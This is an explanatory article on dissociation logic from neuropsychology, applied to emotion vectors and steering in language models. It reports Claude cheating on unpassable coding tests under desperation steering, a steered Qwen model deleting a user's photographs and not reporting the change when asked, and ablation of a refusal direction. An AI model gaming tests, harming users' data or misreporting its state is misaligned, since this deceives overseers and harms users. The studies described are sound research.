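# Single and double dissociations as evidence about emotion in language models

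## What is a dissociation, and why look for one in a language model's emotions?

A dissociation is a finding in which an injury or other intervention changes one ability and leaves another unchanged. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, have long used such findings to argue that some abilities depend on separate systems. Researchers now apply similar reasoning to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models often write as if they had emotions, but the emotion in their writing does not always match what they do next.

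One case comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a programming task with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat by writing code that passed the tests without doing the job. It cheated 30% of the time by default, and every time when the researchers strengthened an internal pattern associated with desperation. Yet the published sample of its work with that pattern strengthened reads like a programmer calmly trying one idea after another.

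The model's tone and its choices could still have the same source, even though only the choices visibly changed. Perhaps the tone shifted too slightly for a reader to notice, or perhaps a stronger intervention would have changed both. Neuropsychologists have faced the same problem with their patients for about seventy years.

### Association, single dissociation and double dissociation

If a patient with a brain injury does badly on two tests, the impairments are associated. If the patient does badly on one and normally on the other, that is a single dissociation. A double dissociation also requires a second patient with the opposite pattern. The same terms apply when the injuries are replaced by any two interventions and the tests by any two measures.

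The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the double dissociation in 1955. According to *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), he wanted to know whether the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, have a specifically visual function. Damage there impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber argued that showing touch survives the same damage would not settle the question, because sight might simply be more vulnerable than touch. Better evidence would include a second lesion elsewhere in the brain that impaired touch and spared sight. He called this combination "conclusive proof". Later neuropsychologists thought this claim too strong, and Lawrence Weiskrantz described the inference as a pragmatic argument, valuable but not logically certain.

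In a familiar example, which Caplan (2018) warns is simplified, damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding language. Two patients with memory disorders show the pattern in more detail. After surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, the patient known as HM could not commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat a string of six digits. KF, who had suffered a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material at a normal rate.

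| | Short-term memory (repeating digits) | Long-term memory (learning new material) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient HM | Spared | Impaired |
| Patient KF | Impaired | Spared |

Either row alone is a single dissociation, and the two rows together make a double dissociation. KF's case was surprising because the leading theory of the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so a failure of the short-term store should have ruined both kinds of memory. HM's case fitted that theory well enough. When the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF from his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, he told her that such a patient was theoretically impossible. The case helped to shift opinion towards models in which information has a separate route into long-term memory.

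For a double dissociation, Teuber required the two patients to have damage in different places. Davies notes that cognitive neuropsychologists, who care more about the components of the mind than about their location in the brain, dropped that condition. With a language model, experimenters usually know the location because they choose which of the model's internal numbers to alter.

### What happens inside a language model

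A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write a reply, it selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces everything this way, whether an apology or code.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Some grasp of emotion helps with this, because an angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one. In post-training, developers teach the model to respond as a particular character, usually a helpful AI assistant, but they cannot specify what the character should do in every situation. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a research summary for general readers, suggests that the model may fill the gaps with what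 it learned about human behaviour in pretraining, including patterns of emotional response.

A language model turns input text into output probabilities by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. The activations at a given layer and token form a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space.

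An emotion vector is a direction associated with an emotion concept. To find the one for desperation, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories about desperate characters, with instructions never to use the word itself or a direct synonym. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations, starting at the fiftieth token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They did the same for 170 other emotions and then subtracted the overall average:

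*v*(desperate) = mean activation on the desperate stories − mean activation across all the emotions

Finally they removed from each vector the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral conversations, since these would only add noise.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, extracted a direction for pain from 25 open-weight models by comparing sentences about pain with neutral sentences and with sentences about fear, anger, misfortune and harmless bodily sensations. If they had used only neutral sentences for comparison, the direction might have represented unpleasantness in general.

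Once researchers have such a direction, they can measure it in the activations, add it to them or remove it. A probe is a simple classifier or projection that reads a property from the activations. In the simplest case, it multiplies the activation vector *h* by the emotion vector *v*, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A high total means that the activations point strongly in that direction. Steering adds the vector while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + *cv*, where the number *c* sets the strength, or dose. Sofroniew and colleagues state doses relative to the typical length of the activation vector at that layer. The dose in the cheating example was 0.05, so the added vector was about one-twentieth as long as a typical activation vector.

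Ablation is the language-model counterpart of a lesion. It removes or zeroes a component of the model, or deletes a direction from the activations. If *u* is the emotion vector scaled to a length of one, ablation replaces each activation vector *h* with *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*, which removes the part of *h* along *u* and leaves the rest intact. Arditi and colleagues found that deleting one direction was enough to stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests.

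### Wording, self-report and behaviour

People who ask whether a model is "acting emotional" may mean different things. One is emotional wording, which is emotion in the text a model writes, such as exclamation marks, apologies or words of distress. It is the easiest output to measure and to change. *Do LLMs "Feel"? (2025)* describes steering that produced the intended emotion in a model's text about 91% of the time. That success rate measures control over tone, but not what the model would do if it had a decision to make.

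A self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own state. In a 2026 study of AI wellbeing, Ren and colleagues showed models a conversation and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how happy it had made them. The answer may contain no emotional wording, only a digit such as 2. A model can also write a grief-stricken poem on request without making any claim about itself.

Behavioural influence is a change in what the model chooses or does, such as whether it cheats on a test or ends a conversation. Ren and colleagues gave their models a function for ending conversations. Tagliabue and colleagues offered models two buttons, one of which might delete the user's photographs, and recorded which one they pressed.

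Some measures fall between self-report and behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude which of two activities it would prefer, for every pairing of 64 activities, and found that steering with emotion vectors shifted its answers. These answers resemble choices, but they are closer to self-report than to behaviour because the model never has to carry out the activity it picks.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) used the pain direction to examine all three outputs. When a model steered at the usual dose completed sentences ending in "I feel:", words such as "guilty" or "worthless" appeared in nine of ten completions, compared with none without steering. The largest model in the study, Qwen2.5-32B, deleted the user's photographs in at least 80% of trials when the only alternative was to switch on a desk lamp. When asked afterwards whether anything had changed, with pain as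 one of five possible answers, the same model never chose pain in 2,880 steered trials, so anyone relying on self-report would have concluded that the steering had no effect.

A single intervention can do this partly because of how a model generates text. Each token depends on the activations at that point and on what the model retrieves from earlier points, and the later layers may use a given direction heavily for one decision and hardly at all for another. Extra activation along the desperation vector could therefore make a shortcut in the code more likely without making a row of capital letters more likely. A shift can also be real but too small to show in the output, because a word that goes from very unlikely to somewhat unlikely will still seldom appear. Ferrara found something similar with joy and calm, which sometimes raised the probability of their own labels among the possible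 answers even though the models largely failed to report them.

Training is another reason a model's words might not reflect its activations. Many chat models have learned in post-training to say that, as an AI, they have no feelings, and a model could keep giving that reply whatever its activations were. This habit does not seem to explain Ferrara's result, however. He repeated the experiment with a version of the smaller Qwen model that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop denying feelings, and it still did not name the pain. Its answers shifted towards a non-emotional option, even when he had injected nothing.

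Self-report also requires a step that the other outputs don't. A model can press a different button just because it is in a different state, but to report that state it must also use information about it in composing its answer. In these experiments, that information was available. A probe placed just before the answer could tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. The smaller models left the injected condition out of their answers at first, but after a little extra training they reported it correctly every time on tasks they had not seen.

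### Two accounts of emotional output

Ren and colleagues opened their study by asking whether a model's expressions of pleasure and pain are "meaningless mimicry" or reflect something real. Most of the views argued in this field fall between those two answers, and each answer has a weaker and a stronger version.

On the mimicry account, a model's emotional output imitates human text. In the surface version, the model copies wording, apologizing after a complaint because apologies usually follow complaints. In the character version, the model simulates a person who has the emotion, so it may act like that person as well as talk like them.

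According to the internal-state account, an emotion-like state inside the model drives both what it says and what it does. This state may be momentary, arising anew from the context as the model produces each piece of text, or persistent, lasting through a conversation just as a bereaved person stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

The character version and the momentary version both allow for something inside the model that represents an emotion and affects its actions, but they differ over whose emotion it is. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings shape the performance. *Functional Emotion Without Character (2026)* adds that human writing contains a pattern of relations among fear, anger, joy and shame, which a model could learn from its training text without acquiring emotions of its own. The accounts also differ over which outputs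 should change together when someone intervenes on the model, so dissociations are relevant to choosing between them.

Anthropic calls what it found "functional emotions". Sofroniew and colleagues define these as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion", and add that internal representations of emotion concepts must cause the patterns. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) do not accept the label. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they argue that an emotion also reorganises how a creature thinks, for example by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions, and that Claude's emotion vectors look more like learned concepts than such states.

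Both sides in that dispute set consciousness aside. The word "functional" refers to what a state does, and the philosopher Williams (2026) explains in *Do bots feel bad?* that a state could play the role of pleasure or pain without anyone consciously experiencing it. Dissociation experiments record text, choices and activations, so they can't settle whether a model feels anything. Anthropic says the same of its own results.

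## Why is a single dissociation weak evidence for two systems?

A single dissociation can arise within one system if one task demands more of that system than the other does. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, illustrate this with walking and running. Many people who walk normally can hardly run, but nobody concludes that walking and running use separate organs. Both use the same legs, heart and lungs, but running needs more from them, so someone whose shared system works at 50% of its capacity may still walk normally while being unable to run.

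Shallice called this kind of dissociation a resource artefact. Davies quotes his example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so we don't need to suppose that the brain has a separate system for them.

### Performance and resources

The argument is easier to follow on a graph that plots performance against the amount of resource left in the system, with one curve for each task. According to Smith's *Course Handout*, the psychologists Norman and Bobrow drew a curve like this in 1975. Most processes have a resource-limited range, where more resource improves performance, followed by a data-limited range, where performance levels off because the available data now limit it.

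Shallice applied such curves to brain damage. Damage reduces the resource, which moves the patient to the left along both curves. If the harder task is already on its slope while the easier task is still on its plateau, the score on the harder task falls and the score on the easier one stays the same. The argument holds for curves of any shape, as long as performance never improves as the resource shrinks.

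The psychologist Karl Lashley reported that rats had serious trouble running a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, no matter which part was destroyed. They could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore show a single dissociation between the two mazes, although Lashley thought that both abilities depended on the same tissue.

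Healthy people can produce misleading dissociations too. In *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory*, volunteers performed a verbal or a spatial memory task, sometimes alongside a second task. A spatial second task disrupted only the spatial memory task, whereas one that occupied the speech system disrupted both. The researchers then reproduced this pattern with a computer model that had no separate verbal and spatial modules. They adjusted a few of the model's parameters to fit the data, so the simulation shows that one system could produce the pattern but doesn't establish that one system does so in people.

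### A model with one internal variable

Suppose a language model has a single internal variable, *s*, which runs from 0 (no desperation) to 1 (extreme desperation). The model's actions shift once *s* passes 0.3, and emotional wording appears once *s* passes 0.6. Steering raises *s* by an amount that depends on the dose.

| Condition | *s* | Have its actions shifted? | Is there emotional wording? |
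|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.1 | No | No |
| Moderate dose | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| High dose | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

Although *s* is the only system here, an experimenter who tried only the moderate dose would find that the model's behaviour changed but its wording didn't. They might then wrongly conclude that one system makes the model act desperate and another makes it sound desperate.

No dose can produce the opposite pattern, emotional wording with normal actions, because *s* would have to be both above 0.6 and no higher than 0.3. Chater and Ganis point out that, for the same reason, there are presumably no patients who can run but not walk, since damage bad enough to stop someone walking would affect running even more. This is why researchers ask for a double dissociation. If a second intervention produced emotional wording and left the actions normal, the one-variable model would be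 wrong.

The exact thresholds don't matter. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, prove the general result for experiments on visual awareness, and the proof works for any two measures. Suppose that measures *A* and *B* both depend on *s* alone and that neither ever falls as *s* rises. Now compare two conditions:

*A*(*s*₁) > *A*(*s*₂) implies that *s*₁ > *s*₂

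*B*(*s*₁) < *B*(*s*₂) implies that *s*₁ < *s*₂

The two conclusions cannot both be true. If *A* is higher in the first condition and *B* is higher in the second, something other than *s* must be involved.

The proof requires this crossover because a single variable can also explain why one intervention changes only the actions and another changes only the wording. Suppose the model starts at *s* = 0.4, where its actions have already shifted but its wording is still plain. Lowering *s* to 0.2 returns the actions to normal and leaves the wording plain. Raising *s* to 0.7 adds emotional wording and leaves the actions as they were. There is no crossover, because the model shows more of both effects at 0.7 than at 0.2.

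Davies describes a related problem with patients. Suppose performance on one task holds up under modest damage and then collapses, while performance on another declines steadily. A mildly injured patient may then do better on the first task, and a severely injured patient better on the second, even if both tasks use the same system. Shallice's solution was to compare the patients with each other on each task, and to require that patient A do better than patient B on one task and worse on the other.

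Some tests of language models, by definition, allow a dissociation in only one direction. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tested whether comprehension and production can dissociate in a language model, as reading and writing can after brain damage. The model passed the comprehension test if it gave the right word a higher probability than one wrong alternative. It passed the production test if the right word was its most probable choice from the entire vocabulary. The most probable word in the vocabulary is also more probable than the one alternative, so no model could pass the production test and fail the comprehension test. Many could pass the comprehension test and fail the production test, but only because the production test is stricter.

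### What a single dissociation does establish

In the example with one variable, the moderate dose still shows that actions and wording are different measures. Anyone who judged behaviour by the tone of the text would have missed the change.

It also shows that the change in behaviour at that dose does not require emotional wording. In the text that Sofroniew and colleagues published, a steered Claude wrote calmly while cheating on its programming task. This counts against the explanation that a model first writes frantic sentences and then acts desperately to match them, which would otherwise be plausible because everything a language model writes becomes part of the text it continues. The calm text does not show whether Claude could write frantically and still behave normally.

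Schmidt and Biafora explain that a single dissociation requires evidence of no effect on the spared measure, and that this measure must be good enough to detect any relevant change. A double dissociation requires less, because both measures visibly change and the experimenter does not have to prove that an effect was zero.

### Classical, strong and trend dissociations

Shallice sorted single dissociations into three grades. In a classical dissociation, the patient performs one task within the normal range and the other well below it. In a strong dissociation, the patient is impaired on both tasks but much worse on one. In a trend dissociation, the patient does only somewhat worse on one task than on the other.

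If healthy people average 100 on each of two tests and rarely score below 80, a patient who scores 98 and 45 shows a classical dissociation. Scores of 70 and 30 would be a strong dissociation, and scores of 70 and 60 would be at most a trend. To identify a classical or strong dissociation, researchers compare each score with those of healthy people and then check that the difference between the two scores is also unusual, as in *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*. Without the second check, a patient who scored 81 and 79 would appear to have one intact ability and one damaged one.

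Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, recommends classical and strong dissociations because they are less likely to be artefacts than trend dissociations, which a slight difference in task difficulty could easily produce. But a difference in difficulty can also produce a classical dissociation. Someone who walks normally but cannot run shows one, and so does the imaginary language model at *s* = 0.4.

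*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues for dropping the grades of dissociation and requiring only a difference between the two tasks, since it holds that nothing else is logically necessary. Simulations showed that this simpler rule detects more dissociations, which would help researchers who study rare patients and need to avoid missing a real difference. But a resource artefact is also a real difference, so better detection doesn't explain its cause.

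Researchers can find a language model's normal range by running it many times without steering and measuring how much its wording and actions vary. They can then compare the steered Claude's cheating rate with the unsteered rate of 30%. A single sample of calm text is not enough to tell whether the average tone stayed the same or moved a little.

### Varying the dose and matching the difficulty

The simplest remedy is to test many doses. In the imaginary model, an experimenter who kept raising the dose would see emotional wording appear at 0.6 and would no longer think that the intervention had no effect on it.

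Real models can change just as abruptly. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered GPT-2 from aggression towards calm at five strengths between 0.005 and 0.05, and used a separate program to rate the emotion in the resulting text. Between strengths of 0.01 and 0.02, the program's probability for anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041, and its probability for joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527. Someone who stopped at 0.01 would have missed this change. The jump need not reflect an abrupt change inside the model. Jeong had GPT-2 always choose its most probable token, so a small change in the probabilities could replace one word with another and send the rest of the text in a new direction.

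The steering strength needed also depends on the emotion. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated the emotional intensity of text that a model wrote at different steering strengths. Between the lowest and highest strengths, the average rating rose from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust, but only from 0.91 to 3.10 for anger. For surprise it went from 1.47 to 1.18, a change the researchers did not consider meaningful. If steering towards surprise changed a model's actions but not its wording, the difference might only mean that this method is bad at producing surprised text.

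Joy's rating peaked at 4.63 and then dropped to 3.83 when the researchers increased the strength further. Schmidt and Biafora's proof does not cover a measure that rises and then falls. If a model's wording became less emotional at very high values of *s* while its actions kept shifting, comparing two of those values could show a crossover even though only *s* varied. Researchers therefore need to know the shape of each measure's curve before they interpret a crossover.

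A second remedy is to match the difficulty of the tasks, such as by choosing versions that healthy people find equally hard. With language models, researchers can instead match the overall harm done by different interventions. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that removing a core set of parameters made a model far worse at predicting text. Its activations also became worse at predicting human brain activity, but this may have been a side effect of the general damage. The paper recommends removing different proportions of the parameters, and comparing lesions that harm language prediction equally but remove different parts of the model.

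Matching requires a common scale, which can be hard to find. Saldaña Ulloa tried to compare the damage that ablation did to comprehension and production by combining the two scores into one index. Some ablations did far more damage than the rest, so the index mostly reflected whichever score had the larger extremes. Ranking the results fixed this, but ranks have a maximum and chance alone could bring the index close to it, so Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the statistic.

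### Plotting one measure against the other

Researchers can't observe a patient's remaining resource, and they may not know how a steering dose translates into *s*. They can avoid the problem by plotting one measure against the other, with one point per condition. Neuropsychologists call the result a performance/performance curve, because it combines two performance/resource curves and leaves out the resource. State-trace plots use the same idea.

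If both measures rise with *s*, all the points should lie on a single curve that never slopes downwards. With actions on the horizontal axis and emotional wording on the vertical axis, the imaginary model's points start at the bottom left, move right as its actions shift, then move up as the emotional wording appears. The top left corner stays empty because *s* alone cannot produce emotional wording with normal actions.

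*Anosognosia and neglect respond differently to the same treatments* (Beschin, Cocchini and colleagues, 2012) applied this kind of reasoning to five stroke patients. All five had neglect (they failed to attend to one side of space) and anosognosia (they were unaware of their own paralysis). The researchers tried three treatments with short-lived effects. These are two patients' scores before and immediately after optokinetic stimulation, which uses moving visual patterns. A score of 100 represents the most severe symptoms.

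| | Neglect, before and after | Unawareness, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 100, 100 | 94.4, 13.9 |
| Patient 4 | 78, 30 | 83.3, 83.3 |

After treatment, patient 1 had much worse neglect than patient 4 and was much more aware of her paralysis. A line between their points on the graph would slope downwards, so the points can't both lie on one rising curve. Patient 1's neglect score was already at its maximum, and the tests might have missed a slight improvement, but that would not have brought her close to patient 4's score of 30.

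The comparison assumes that the two patients would have had the same curve. Experiments on language models can avoid that assumption, because researchers can test the same model at every dose and restore it exactly between trials.

### When the spared task is the harder one

A difference in difficulty can explain why a patient fails only the harder of two tasks, but not why a patient fails only the easier one. A single dissociation of the second kind can therefore be strong evidence for two systems, even without a second patient.

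KF was such a case. He could barely repeat digits but learned new material normally, even though the leading theory treated learning as the more demanding ability.

Davies gives another example from reading. A missile injury had left the patient GR unable to convert print into sound. When he read single words aloud, he often said a different word with a related meaning, such as "sister" for "daughter" or "hangman" for "guilty". The dominant theory held that readers must convert print into sound before they can understand it. GR's mistakes showed that he understood at least some of the meaning without that step.

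In both cases, the theory under test specified which ability depended on the other. Researchers could test healthy readers to find out whether common or rare words are harder. It is less obvious whether a language model needs more desperation to cheat or to write in capital letters. In the imaginary model, the actions shift first only because the example gives them the lower threshold. To find the order in a real model, researchers would have to steer it across a range of doses. If its actions always shifted before its wording, a different intervention that changed only the wording would be hard to explain with one variable. Together, the two results would form a double dissociation.

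## Does a double dissociation prove that there are two systems?

No. A crossover rules out the simplest rival explanation, in which a single variable raises both measures. Other explanations survive, including some in which every part of the system contributes to both abilities. In steps, the argument for separate systems runs as follows:

1. One injury impairs task A and spares task B. Another impairs B and spares A.
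2. Injuries remove or weaken parts of the mind but do not add new ones.
3. Both patients had the same mental architecture before their injuries.
4. If A and B depended on exactly the same parts, no two injuries could have these opposite effects.
5. Therefore A depends on some part that B does not need, and B depends on some part that A does not need.

People often draw the stronger conclusion that one system performs A and another performs B. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, quote a 1976 paper's claim that double dissociations should at the very least yield "a taxonomy of functional subsystems". Step 5 does not go that far, and some of the premises behind it are open to doubt.

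### Do injuries only subtract?

The neuropsychologist Max Coltheart calls the second premise subtractivity. Davies explains that it can still hold when patients find a new way to do an old task, because they may be putting undamaged parts to a new use.

Such workarounds can produce a double dissociation by themselves. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater compares writing on a blackboard with picking fruit. Most people do both standing up, with their preferred hand. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the other one but can't write properly. Someone who injures both legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. Healthy people use the same limbs for both tasks, and only the backup strategies differ.

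Researchers have to assume the third premise, universality, when they study patients, but not when they study a language model, because they can try both interventions on identical copies of the model. Subtractivity is harder to apply to language models, because steering adds activation instead of removing it.

### Can shared parts produce opposite impairments?

The fourth premise fails if both tasks use the same two parts of a system, but to different degrees. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, imagines a person who names shapes using two modules in a row. The first module processes rectangles more easily than ovals, and the second does the reverse. A mild injury to the first leaves the person unable to name ovals, while a mild injury to the second leaves them unable to name rectangles. There are two modules, but naming either shape requires both. The double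 dissociation is in effect two resource artefacts that point in opposite directions.

Chater gives the example of two athletes with blisters, one from throwing the javelin and the other from putting the shot. Each struggles with the event that caused the blisters and performs the other event normally. Both events use almost the whole body, including the same hand, but they press on different parts of the skin.

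A double dissociation can occur even in a system that does not divide into distinct parts. Shallice describes two patients with blind spots, one of whom can see at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other at 15 but not at 9. This is a double dissociation, but it would make little sense to say that the brain has one system for 9 degrees and another for 15, because the injuries affect different places in a continuous map of the visual field.

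Even if the fourth premise holds, the specialised parts may be tiny. Some people are allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and others are allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Chater points out that someone who knew nothing about anatomy might infer two digestive systems, when a single system digests both foods and only some of the chemistry differs. The size of a dissociation is therefore a poor guide to how much of the system is separate. An intervention on a language model might change only its wording by altering one small component late in the computation, even if everything before that component also shaped the model's actions.

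### Damaging small neural networks

Researchers could test the fourth premise directly by training an artificial neural network with no built-in modules on two tasks, damaging it, and seeing whether the tasks dissociated.

Bullinaria and Chater trained small networks to copy a string of eight binary digits, except that if the first four digits were all ones or all zeros, the network had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the main rule and 32 followed the exception. A typical network had eight input units, sixteen hidden units between input and output, and eight output units. The researchers then damaged the networks in various ways and counted the errors.

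| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Rescaling every connection equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |

The first two rows form a double dissociation with a crossover, even though the network had no built-in modules for the rule and the exception. Bullinaria and Chater doubted that the result would apply to brains. The network had only about twice as many hidden units as it needed, so a single unit or connection could have a large effect on the output.

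They also found that standard statistics could mislead. They ran 10,000 tests with random connection strengths, so the network had learned nothing. A difference between rule and exception that should have occurred about once by chance occurred in 85 of the tests. With a different training task, they found far fewer dissociations than chance predicted.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), reports what happened when the two researchers used larger networks. The double dissociations disappeared, leaving only single dissociations in which irregular items suffered more than regular ones. The total input to an output unit *i* is a sum of contributions from the hidden units:

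total input to *i* = *w*ᵢ₁*a*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*a*ₙ

Here *a* is the activation of a hidden unit and *w* is the strength of its connection to *i*. Removing one contribution can change the answer if it is large compared with the total, but makes little difference if it is one of hundreds of small contributions. The second arrangement is called distributed coding. In a network with 30 hidden units, Bullinaria found many contributions larger than the total, which is possible because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. He found very few in a network with 100 hidden units. He concluded that avoiding these small-scale effects may take tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

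Regular items survive damage better because items that follow the same pattern strengthen one another during training. In Bullinaria's model of reading aloud, extra training on "dint" improved the pronunciation of "tint", whereas training on "pint" made it worse. The network therefore learns regular words sooner and can lose more connections before it gets them wrong.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, seemed to contradict this finding. His network learned to read 40 words by converting their spelling into meaning and their meaning into sound. Connections from the spelling units produced a rough version of the meaning, and a loop through a set of "clean-up" units refined it. Removing 20% of the connections from the spelling units severely impaired the network's reading of abstract words but largely spared its reading of concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections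 from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired its reading of concrete words more than abstract ones.

Real patients show similar patterns. A patient known as CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

Every connection in Plaut's network helped to process both concrete and abstract words. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the clean-up loop, while abstract words depended more on the first, rough pass. This is Glymour's two-module example in a trained network. Bullinaria accepts the result and thinks the disagreement is mostly about whether to call the two damaged pathways "modules", which he would rather not do.

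Bullinaria later found an exception to his rule. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and presented the irregular items about 30 times as often. Frequency protected the irregular items about as much as regularity protected the regular ones. He could then produce a crossover in a fully distributed network by choosing how many hidden units to remove in one case and how many connections in the other. This took careful balancing, but he notes that real languages contain a similar balance, because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

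Larger networks and distributed coding therefore make accidental double dissociations less likely without ruling them out. Double dissociations can also result from selecting extreme cases. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributes them to the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a network at random many times, a few lesions will happen to harm one task more, and a few will harm the other more. Someone who tried hundreds of steering vectors on a language model and reported only the two most contrasting results could produce a double dissociation by chance in the same way. Testing those two vectors again on new prompts would show whether the contrast was real.

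### How much can patterns of impairment reveal?

Glymour asked whether any method could infer the mind's architecture from patients' abilities, even with unlimited patients. He required only that researchers would eventually settle on the right answer and never change their minds, even if they couldn't tell when they had found it.

Suppose a person can say or write a word after hearing or reading it, which makes four abilities. According to one theory, all four pass through a single hub. A patient can say the words she hears and write the words she reads, but cannot write the words she hears. If damage always destroys a part completely, her case refutes the theory. Her hearing, her writing and the hub all work, so she should be able to write the words she hears.

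If damage can be partial, the single hub is possible again, because her pattern could be a resource artefact. Glymour showed that if damage is always complete, researchers can tell this theory apart from five alternatives by noting which combinations of abilities occur. If damage can be partial, they can't do so without knowing how much each ability demands of each part. He therefore recommended more effort to establish those demands.

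In *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* (2001), which Davies cites among the sceptical literature, Van Orden, Pennington and Stone argue that the search for dissociations assumes that modules exist. A theory of separate modules needs pure cases, meaning patients who have lost only one ability. When a supposedly pure case turns out to have other problems, researchers can add a criterion that excludes it and look for a purer one. They can also split a module in two to explain a new pattern. Van Orden and colleagues argue that this process never has to stop, so there is no fixed list of pure cases or modules. Their criticism is strongest when researchers decide which cases count after seeing the results.

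### Reversed association

The proof that a crossover rules out a single variable assumes that neither measure falls as the variable rises. Without that assumption, a single variable can produce a crossover by raising one measure and lowering the other. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, noted that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, and proposed a stricter test called reversed association.

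A reversed association requires two comparisons. In one, both measures rise together. In the other, one rises and the other falls. Suppose that measures *A* and *B* depend on a single variable *s*:

*A* = *f*(*s*) and *B* = *g*(*s*)

Suppose also that *f* and *g* are monotonic, meaning that each always rises or always falls as *s* increases. Then each value of *A* corresponds to one value of *s*, which in turn fixes *B*:

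*B* = *g*(*f*⁻¹(*A*))

If *f* and *g* both rise or both fall, *B* always rises with *A*. If one rises and the other falls, *B* always falls as *A* rises. On a state-trace plot, which shows one measure against the other, all the conditions must therefore lie on a single rising or falling curve.

Here are invented results for a language model under four conditions, with emotional wording rated from 0 to 10:

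| Condition | Cheating rate | Emotional wording |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30% | 2 |
| Vector 1, low dose | 50% | 3 |
| Vector 1, high dose | 80% | 5 |
| Vector 2 | 40% | 7 |

The first three conditions lie on a rising curve, so one variable could explain them. With vector 2, the model cheats less than with the low dose of vector 1 (40% against 50%) but uses more emotional wording (7 against 3). Those two conditions alone could lie on a falling curve, perhaps because the variable is something like composure, which makes the model both calmer and more willing to cheat.

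The four conditions together rule out both kinds of curve. When the conditions are ordered from least to most cheating, the wording scores are 2, 7, 3 and 5, so they rise, fall and rise again. If the differences are larger than random variation, no single variable with monotonic effects can explain the scores.

The test depends on monotonic effects, and real measures can violate that condition, as the ratings for joy did when they peaked and then dropped at a higher steering strength. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence* (2003), add that a reversed association does not show that two processes can vary independently. In their example, one process has the value *p* and the other is always −*p*². If measure *A* is the sum of the two, it equals *p* − *p*². Let measure *B* simply equal *p*:

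| *p* | *A* = *p* − *p*² | *B* = *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |

*A* rises and then falls while *B* keeps rising, which is a reversed association. Yet changing *p* always changes the other process as well.

### Are two variables the same as two systems?

Newell and Dunn (2008), in *Dimensions in data*, recommended replacing arguments from dissociation with state-trace analysis, and suggested that psychologists who did so might find less need for theories with several processes. One attraction of the method, which Sadil, Cowell and Huber (2019) call "scale-free", is that it uses only the order of the scores. If a researcher squared every wording score in the example, the points would still not lie on one curve.

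The main objection is that the number of variables need not match the number of systems. A single radio has separate controls for volume and tone. Conversely, two systems that always became stronger and weaker together could produce a single curve.

In *State-trace analysis*, Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) used a recurrent neural network, which feeds some of its earlier activity back into itself, to demonstrate the problem. Theorists generally regard such a network as a single system, but its results fell on different curves when the researchers changed one parameter, its learning rate. A simpler, one-layer network produced a single curve.

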